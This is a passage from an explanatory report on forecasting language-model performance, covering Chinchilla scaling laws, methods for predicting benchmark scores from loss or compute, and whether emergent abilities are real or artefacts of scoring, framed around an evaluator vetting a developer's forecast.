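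These differences look tiny, partly because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 2.141 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 11.8 percent for the token that actually came next, and a loss of 1.960 corresponds to 14.1 percent. At the floor, the best that any model could do, the probability would be 16.2 percent. A hundredfold increase in compute thus closes about half the gap between 11.8 percent and that limit.

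Because the curve is flat, an evaluator can predict loss fairly well even from an uncertain compute figure. The predicted loss is 1.932 at a third of 10^25 FLOP and 1.895 at three times that figure. A threefold error in counting the chips therefore changes the predicted loss by less than the standard error of the floor, which is 0.03. The flatness also makes loss a poor guide to how much compute went into a model, since a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

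The choice of constants matters more as the forecast moves further from the data. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of DeepMind's experiments, the original constants give a loss of 2.295 and the re-fitted ones 2.306. At 10^24 FLOP, they give 1.900 and 1.960. This gap of 0.060 is nearly as large as the drop in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute in the table, even though both sets of constants come from the same experiments.

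### Models with an unusual split

The losses in the table assume that the developer split compute optimally between model size and training data. Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. The re-fitted formula gives it a loss of 2.000, with a penalty of 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data. Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, with penalties of 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. With the optimal split, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss using about half the compute.

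Developers now often depart from the best split in the opposite direction, training small models on far more text than the rule suggests. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. A company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained on more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

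If the Chinchilla constants applied to Qwen3-8B, its loss would be about 2.01, and a developer could have reached that loss with a tenth of the compute by training a larger model on less text. Almost all of the remaining excess loss comes from the model's size, because a model with 8 billion parameters could not get below 1.99 even with unlimited text. The real figures will differ, because Alibaba used other data and a newer design, and a ratio of 4,500 tokens per parameter is far outside the range in which anyone has checked these constants. But an evaluator who enters only the total compute of a small, heavily trained model into the formula will still underestimate its loss.

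### How well the formula has held up

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the dimensions it had published for the same models. They repeated the fit with three different sets of counts and got a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. When they multiplied every count by the same number, the best ratio changed but still held steady as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count affected the results more, because it changes a small model's size by a much larger percentage than a large model's. At the extremes they tried, where the added number was almost as large as the smallest model's parameter count, the estimated floor on loss moved between 1.57 and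 1.90.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla advice, which seems right for dividing a compute budget. Their results are less reassuring for predicting the loss itself, because the estimated loss floor depends heavily on how researchers count parameters in small models.

*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that links the penalties for size and data instead of simply adding them. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss. But its error was about three times as large for runs far outside the fitted range as for runs inside it, and the new formula did only slightly better there. When both formulas were fitted to a smaller selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range was about six times the new formula's. A close fit to past runs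 is therefore weak evidence that a formula will accurately predict a run far outside their range, especially if the past runs are few.

Researchers have established that, for one mix of data and one well-tuned training method, loss falls smoothly as compute increases across several orders of magnitude, and a developer can forecast it some way ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one set of conditions to another. The loss is also an average, and performance on individual tasks may level off or get worse while it improves, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

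### Data, repetition and design

Changing the training data can move the whole curve. The floor E depends on the text and is lower when the text is more predictable. The best split of compute between model size and data seems to be less sensitive to the choice of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, however, found that better data favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues doubt that data quality explains one of DeepSeek's results, because they used the same collection of web pages and got a result much closer to Chinchilla's. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the collection, which holds only about 30 billion tokens, more than once.

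The Chinchilla formula counts repeated text the same as new text, although a second pass presumably improves a model less than the first. DeepMind trained each of its models on less than one full pass through the training set, so D in the fit always meant fresh text. DeepMind's projections show that the best split of compute between model size and data requires 21 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. A developer with less text than that has to repeat it, generate more or accept a higher loss than the formula gives. The same applies to anyone training on a small specialised collection, such as one ministry's network logs.

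Studies conflict on whether a network's design changes the slope of the scaling curve. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error without changing the slope, so a new design would reduce the error by the same percentage at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, which implies different slopes. The two groups compared different networks, and both findings may be right for the networks they tested. A forecaster cannot tell in advance whether an untested design will change only the height of the curve or its slope as well.

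Losses reported by different developers are hard to compare, even when they are accurate, because each developer splits text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. To compare a loss of 1.91 from one company with 1.95 from another, an evaluator would have to run both models on the same text and divide each model's total loss by a common unit, such as the number of characters. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model's loss fell on text like its training data, its loss on books and Wikipedia also fell, with a roughly constant gap between the two, but they did not test anything like network logs.

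### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no formula as well tested as Chinchilla's. Performance is usually measured as the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so a power law cannot fit the whole range. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves instead. Three numbers define each curve: its ceiling, its steepness and the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. After experiments totaling more than 400,000 chip-hours, they used the early part of one very long run to forecast the rest, and the forecast remained accurate up to 100,000 chip-hours.

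Reinforcement learning can be predictable, but in a narrower sense. The curve describes success on the kind of problem the model is practising, and a forecaster needs results from the start of the run to fit it. Different training methods also led to different ceilings, so a method that looks better early on may finish lower.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports S-shaped curves for the best benchmark scores that models reach after post-training. The curves plot these scores against pretraining compute, so they do not show how much additional reinforcement learning raises the scores.

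An evaluator should subtract any compute spent on reinforcement learning before using the Chinchilla formula. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of a model's 10^25 FLOP, the pretraining compute was 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the expected loss rises from 1.912 to 1.916.

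## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

In her second inference, the evaluator uses her predicted loss of about 1.91 to predict a benchmark score. Developers make the same inference before large training runs, and some have published their forecasts alongside the results.

### The two-stage method

Many of these forecasts work in two stages. The developer first predicts the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast how two models from the openly published OLMo 2 family would score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

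One of the eight, HellaSwag, gives the beginning of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. In one scene, a woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct continuation, she wets the dog and it runs away again. In one of the wrong ones, she gets into a bathtub with it. The testing software calculates how probable each continuation is according to the model and counts the most probable as the model's answer. The task loss is the model's penalty on the correct continuation alone, divided by its length in bytes so that long answers do not count for more. This loss is on a different scale from the evaluator's 1.91.

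For the first stage, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, with new constants for each benchmark. The second stage is

accuracy = b − h/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

When the task loss L is very low, accuracy approaches b, which is close to 1. When the loss is high, accuracy is lower by h, near the level of guessing. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two levels, and k sets how steeply accuracy drops. The curve is S-shaped because weak models score near the level of guessing and strong models already answer most questions correctly, so lowering the loss raises accuracy mainly for models in between.

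### A worked example

MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Bhagia and colleagues fitted these formulas for it:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The smaller of the two target models has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The penalty for size is 0.208 and the penalty for data is 0.095, so the task loss is 0.753. The second formula converts this loss to an accuracy of 52 percent. The table also shows the other target model and the smallest and largest models used for the fit.

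| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Task loss | Accuracy from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the fit | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.427 | 27% |
| Largest in the fit | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.939 | 39% |
| Smaller target | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.753 | 52% |
| Larger target | 13.2 billion | 5 trillion | 0.719 | 54% |

The smaller target actually scored about 49 percent and the larger about 51. The forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues missed by 0.6 and 0.3 points. The worked example is further off because the published constants are rounded to two decimal places. An exponent published as 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235, and that range alone moves the forecast for the smaller target from 50 to 53 percent.

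The second stage can magnify errors from the first. For the smaller target, an error of 0.01 in the task loss changes the predicted MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points. On the steepest part of the HellaSwag curve, the same error changes the predicted accuracy by 2.3 points.

The formulas also predict that, even with unlimited parameters and training text, MMLU loss would fall only to 0.45 and accuracy would reach only 77 percent. Leading models already score well above that, although their prompts usually list all the answer options. An evaluator therefore cannot apply these constants to another family of models or another way of asking the questions.

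### What the ladder predicted well and badly

Bhagia and colleagues call their small models a ladder. They trained models of four sizes, each for four durations ranging from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, with the same design and data mix as the two target models. The 16 runs together took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute used for the targets. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated to 80 times as much compute for the smaller target and 200 times as much for the larger. To fit the second stage, the team also used about 1,400 copies of the ladder models saved during training.

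The forecasts missed by about 4 points on average. The table shows the errors for the smaller target, first using task loss to link the two stages and then using loss on general web text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error with task loss (points) | Error with web-text loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
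| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

The web-text loss did better on average, mainly because it gave much better forecasts for the science questions. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss, partly because it did better on the two benchmarks with the most questions, where chance has less influence. For a model that gets half its answers right, a score on 500 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for 14,042 questions. The recommendation may be sound, but nobody could have known from the general method alone which loss would suit which benchmark.

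A developer can get some warning before the large run that a forecast may be inaccurate. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated across its last ten saved copies. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second stage. The warning is imperfect, since the task loss fluctuated less on ARC-Challenge than on CommonsenseQA, but the final forecast was much worse on ARC-Challenge.

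Training the ladder of small models with less compute also makes its predictions less accurate. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2 percent to 0.1 percent of that used to train the smaller target model, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 percent to about 12 percent.

### The trouble with wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why developers can forecast loss much better than particular abilities. Citing this paper, Bhagia and colleagues explain that much of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. These probabilities affect which answer the model chooses, but the task loss depends only on the correct answer.

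Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a medical question a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.08, so it gets the question right. A larger model has learnt more medicine, so it gives both answers higher probabilities, 0.20 for the correct one and 0.25 for the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the exact accuracy, a forecaster has to know how the probability of the most likely wrong answer will change on each question, and the average loss on correct answers does not contain that information.

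Bhagia and colleagues tried a different loss that takes the wrong options into account. It predicted accuracy better in the second stage but made the overall forecast worse, raising the error on MMLU from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new loss varied over such a narrow range that tiny errors in the first stage became large ones in the second. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83 percent as the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

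Scores are even harder to forecast in the usual exam format, where the model sees all the options together and answers with a letter. Small models do no better than chance at this, so forecasters can't extrapolate from their results. Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using results from the target models' own training. They waited until the larger model was a quarter of the way through its run and the smaller one about halfway. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to finish a run, but would already have paid for much of it.

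### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from much smaller models. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to the mean logarithm of the pass rate, without using the loss. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests.

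On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 10 percent is as large as one from 10 to 100 percent, so slow early progress becomes visible. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so forecasters can use only problems that the smaller models sometimes solve. The hardest problems, which may interest a security evaluator most, are the most likely to be excluded. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the overall trend stayed smooth.

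Meta used the two-stage method for Llama 3, predicting the loss on the correct answers from training compute and then converting that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia and colleagues point out that Meta's result covers only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and that earlier forecasts of this kind needed at least 5 percent of the target model's compute. Their own forecasts were least accurate on ARC-Challenge.

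### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, argue that developers should predict accuracy directly from compute. Their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy and C the training compute. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. In an invented case where every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, a model that starts at 9 percent would go to 30, 55, 74 and then 86 percent. The gains are 21, 25, 19 and 12 points, so this simple formula also traces an S.

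The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict how runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute would score on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a difficult programming benchmark the error was 1.5 points, but the models scored so low that this was 13 percent of the score.

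When Krajewski and colleagues applied two-stage methods to their own data, the average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct, one-stage formula. They attribute the difference to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next. Bhagia and colleagues found two-stage prediction more accurate. Their one-stage formula missed by more than 30 points on average, and for one benchmark the fitted curve did not change with model size.

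The number of constants may explain this better than the number of stages. Bhagia and colleagues fitted seven constants to the final results of 16 runs, while the Apple formula has two constants and was fitted to many more runs. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve with six constants. It matched the smaller runs more closely than the simple formula, but its average error on the larger runs was 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the simple formula.

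The Apple forecasts were also much easier to make, since they covered less than a sevenfold gap in compute. Their errors therefore do not show that the direct formula would beat the OLMo ladder across an 80- or 200-fold gap. The formula also requires a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, the Apple team had to go back to a formula with separate terms for parameters and data.

### Learning from other people's models

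An outsider cannot train a ladder of small models using a company's secret recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by fitting scaling laws to about 100 public models instead of training new ones.

Pooling models from different developers is difficult because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. One family might need 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain level and another 10^24. Once both have reached it, the same curve should predict how either will do on a harder task. The researchers used this approach to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry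 out tasks in several steps, based on simpler benchmarks.

The evaluator could use this method without the developer's help, but besides the figure of 10^25 FLOP, she would need either the model's results on ordinary benchmarks or enough results from other models in its family to estimate how efficient the family is. She would then be predicting scores mostly from other scores and less from compute.

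Zhang and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores models reach after post-training, which are closer to what a buyer wants to know. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Each curve shows the score that only about 2 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for hard competition mathematics and 42 percent for graduate-level science questions.

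To check whether the curves held over time, they fitted each curve to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so an estimate of the mathematics score that 10^24 FLOP can achieve soon becomes too low. The periods were mostly three months long and ended in March 2025, and the test covered only compute levels that both periods shared. It is good evidence that a curve holds from one quarter to the next, but weaker evidence about models several years apart.

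Compute improved these predictions modestly. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share of models by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while the S-shaped curve, which used compute, missed it by 2.2. On a second measure, which also reflects how far scores lie from the line, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

The curves describe the best models, and the model being evaluated may score far below them. Before post-training, models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than models trained with less. The attainable score is a rough estimate of what a very good developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. If a supplier claims a much higher score, the evaluator has reason to ask about leaked test questions or uncounted compute.

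### When the trend fails

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) challenge the practice of predicting benchmark scores from loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined results from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues looked at how the score on each task changed as the loss fell, and counted the trend as predictable if the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential.

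Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, met that standard. As the models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. The work gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently.

Falling scores, known as inverse scaling, can occur when a test penalises something that ordinary training rewards. For example, if a test asks for a famous proverb with a new last word, a model that has learnt the proverb better may be more likely to give the usual ending and fail. The two-stage method cannot predict such a reversal from models that are still improving, because its S-shaped curve only rises as the loss falls.

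Measuring the loss on a different text can also change the trend. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on ordinary web pages, models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same line on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, RedPajama looked better when the loss was measured on web pages, and C4 looked better when it was measured on code. The models and their scores had not changed. The loss on code was probably a poor guide to the models' reading ability, since the two collections prepare a model differently for code.

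Small changes to a test had similar effects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both the 2024 study and a later one. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in the later one. The studies used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in the earlier study but not in the later one, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues left out another task because an old version of the testing software contained wrong answer keys.

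### Why the studies disagree

The 39 percent figure covers only the straight-line trend that Lourie and colleagues tested for, not all forecasting methods. The two-stage method uses an S-shaped curve, and the Apple formula produces one. Some of the study's 28 failures follow such a curve, but that does not always make them predictable. If every small model still scores at chance level, a forecaster cannot tell from those scores where the rise will begin.

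The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, because the re-analysis used a broader collection of 46. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and another benchmark, Winogrande, out of their main set of eight because the results were noisy. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted their formula. Both decisions are reasonable when developing a method, but they mean that the published errors apply to tests that give relatively clear results. Developers already favour such tests because they show progress in small models.

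Selection cannot explain everything, however, because results for the same benchmark also differed between studies. Krajewski and colleagues predicted ARC-Challenge to within 0.7 points, while the OLMo forecasts missed it by more than 10. Krajewski and colleagues also predicted Winogrande to within 1.2 points, though Bhagia and colleagues had found it too noisy. Whether a benchmark is predictable depends on which models are tested and how.

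In the successful forecasts, the small models were trained with the same recipe as the large one and already did clearly better than chance. The tests had many questions or gave steady results across checkpoints. Most of the forecasts also stopped at the end of pretraining, although the evaluator will install a model that has gone through post-training.

Average scores across benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on single benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues forecast the average of ten benchmarks to within 1.2 points, after rescaling the multiple-choice scores, while their separate forecasts for the same ten missed by 1.7 points on average. But an overall score can be a poor predictor of knowledge in the subject an evaluator cares about, such as chemistry. Across the study's models, scores on the computer security questions in MMLU accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the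 overall MMLU score, while scores on the college chemistry questions accounted for only 40 percent.

### Checks on a forecast

An evaluator who receives a forecast from a developer can ask for evidence on these points:

1. **Timing and range.** The developer should have recorded the forecast before testing the model and given a range as well as a single number. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that their own work reports average errors without reliable ranges.
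2. **The smaller models.** They should share the target's data, design and training method. The developer should also state how much more compute the target used than the largest of them.
3. **A rehearsal.** The developer can hide the largest of the small models and predict its score from the rest. A method that fails across a tenfold gap deserves little trust across a hundredfold one.
4. **Every benchmark tried.** The list should include those the developer dropped, with the reasons.
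5. **Noise and guessing.** The evaluator needs the number of questions, the fluctuation between saved copies and proof that the small models did better than chance.
6. **The same test.** The prompts, answer options and stage of training should match those of the model she will install.
7. **Another way of fitting.** If a different curve or a different text for measuring the loss changes the forecast by several points, the range should be at least that wide.
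8. **The error she can afford.** Her invented standard for the overnight alerts was to pass on 995 of every 1,000 genuine intrusions. Even if a forecast for such a test were accurate to within 2 points, it could not distinguish a system that misses 5 intrusions in 1,000 from one that misses 25.

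## Checking whether an ability will appear suddenly

Forecasts of benchmark scores fail when every small model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extrapolate. The evaluator then can't tell whether a model trained with ten times the compute would also fail or would do the job well. A supplier may promise that its next model will do what the current one can't, or an attacker's next model may gain an ability that the evaluator's defences don't allow for. Some arguments for legal duties that apply above a fixed amount of compute are based on the same concern.

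Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly "emergent". The usual definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They measured size mainly by training compute, and looked for tasks on which models scored at chance level up to some amount of compute and well above chance beyond that amount.

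One example is the arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. The test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose above that level at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did so only at about 10^23 FLOP, so they needed about five times as much compute for the same ability.

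Models needed more compute to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, at roughly 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without that change.

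Wei and colleagues list abilities that emerge at scales from 8.9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a nearly 30,000-fold range. They warn that these thresholds aren't fixed, since better data or training can lower them. For example, fine-tuning on written instructions made one family of models worse at 7 × 10^21 FLOP and below, and better only at about 10^23 FLOP, but another team soon got the benefit in much smaller models of a different design.

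People who call an ability emergent may be making any of these claims:

- the score rises sharply;
- nobody could have predicted the rise from smaller models;
- the larger model works in a new way inside;
- the ability depends on reaching a certain amount of compute, or a certain loss.

The evaluator mostly needs to know whether she can predict an ability's rise, because even a sharp rise does her little harm if she expects it. A gradual rise can still surprise her if nobody measured the early part.

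### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their main example is exact match, which counts an answer only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

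| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the average number of errors falls from five to two, but the model still gets almost nine answers in ten wrong. A further rise to 0.95 removes only one and a half more errors per answer, yet the share of fully correct answers grows more than fivefold. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not strictly true, and Schaeffer and colleagues use it only as an approximation.

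The formula also connects exact match to loss. A token's loss is −ln p, so the score is e^(−L × loss). If the loss on the answer's tokens follows a power law, so does the negative logarithm of the score. Krajewski and colleagues used this form to forecast accuracy directly from compute. A jump of this kind is therefore predictable in principle.

The rise is also less abrupt than it looks. Suppose the loss per token on a ten-token answer halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The exact-match score then rises from 2 to 14, 37 and 61 percent over a thousandfold increase in compute. The rise looks sudden partly because developers train few large models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) in which accuracy on three-digit addition was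 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Most of the rise happened in the thirteenfold gap between the last two models, where there was no other model. If each answer had three digits and the models got each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit would have been 22, 43 and 93 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the answers by exact match, the ability seemed to jump for answers four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

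They also counted where the jumps in BIG-Bench occur. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list one researcher labelled by hand, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This count would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would show the most jumps whatever the cause. Some jumps may also be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models make some 88,000 combinations, and a few curves among so many will jump sharply by accident.

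Schaeffer and colleagues showed the mechanism most directly in their vision experiments, where they created the jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that named handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but showed a jump when only fully correct sequences counted. The experiments prove that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it did.

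The argument is weaker for multiple-choice tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the mechanism with a hidden score that rises steadily with scale, z = a log s + b, and a threshold τ. The model fails a question while z is below τ and passes once z is above it, so performance on that question jumps. Average accuracy over a thousand questions with different thresholds would rise gradually, unless the model crossed many of the thresholds at about the same scale. Those questions must then have shared an obstacle, such as the model's inability to answer with a letter. Wei and colleagues had already objected that partial credit on long answers cannot explain jumps on tests like Word in Context, which have no long answers.

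The jump can matter even when its cause is smooth. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that users and policymakers often care about an all-or-nothing measure. Suppose the ministry's system had to write a ten-token firewall rule after each intrusion, and a rule with one wrong token might block the wrong computer. At 99 percent accuracy per token, almost one rule in ten would be faulty. To get 995 rules in 1,000 right, the model would need 99.95 percent per-token accuracy. To the analyst, the system would seem useless for years of steady improvement and then become useful rather quickly. The evaluator could still have followed the improvement if she had recorded accuracy per token all along.

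### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

If scoring explained every jump, continuous metrics would remove them all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

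On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. One metric was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75.

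The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached 2.2. A model can improve to 0.75 without getting better at picking the right answer. If it puts 70 percent on an option picked at random and 10 percent on each of the other three, its average Brier score is 1.02. Spreading the probability evenly improves the score to 0.75. So a smooth curve under a continuous metric is good evidence of a growing ability only if the score becomes better than guessing would achieve.

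Snell and colleagues also found that the threshold still appeared when they scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric. It isn't settled why. A model that hasn't learned the answer format could do poorly on many exam questions at once, but Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how hard the questions are.

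This result is better evidence that improvement began late than that it was sudden. Accuracy on MMLU rose gradually as loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster with only weaker models would have seen no sign of this improvement, but one with a few models just below 2.2 could have begun to fit a curve.

### Compute or loss

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored alike when they had the same loss. They therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. On this definition, compute affects whether an ability emerges only by lowering the loss.

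The re-fitted Chinchilla formula shows how far apart the two can be. With the best split between model size and data, a developer reaches a loss of 2.2 with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters needs about 1.5 trillion tokens to get there, which takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, over three times as much. Both would cross the threshold at the same loss but at different amounts of compute. (This only illustrates the effect, because Du and colleagues used other text and another way of splitting it into tokens.)

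For the same reason, the evaluator cannot compare her predicted loss of 1.91 with their 2.2 and conclude that her model has passed the threshold. The threshold may differ between models even when their losses are measured on the same text. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, that differed only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same web pages, and the second version began to improve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. The loss threshold therefore seems to depend on the mix of training data.

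### Sudden changes during training

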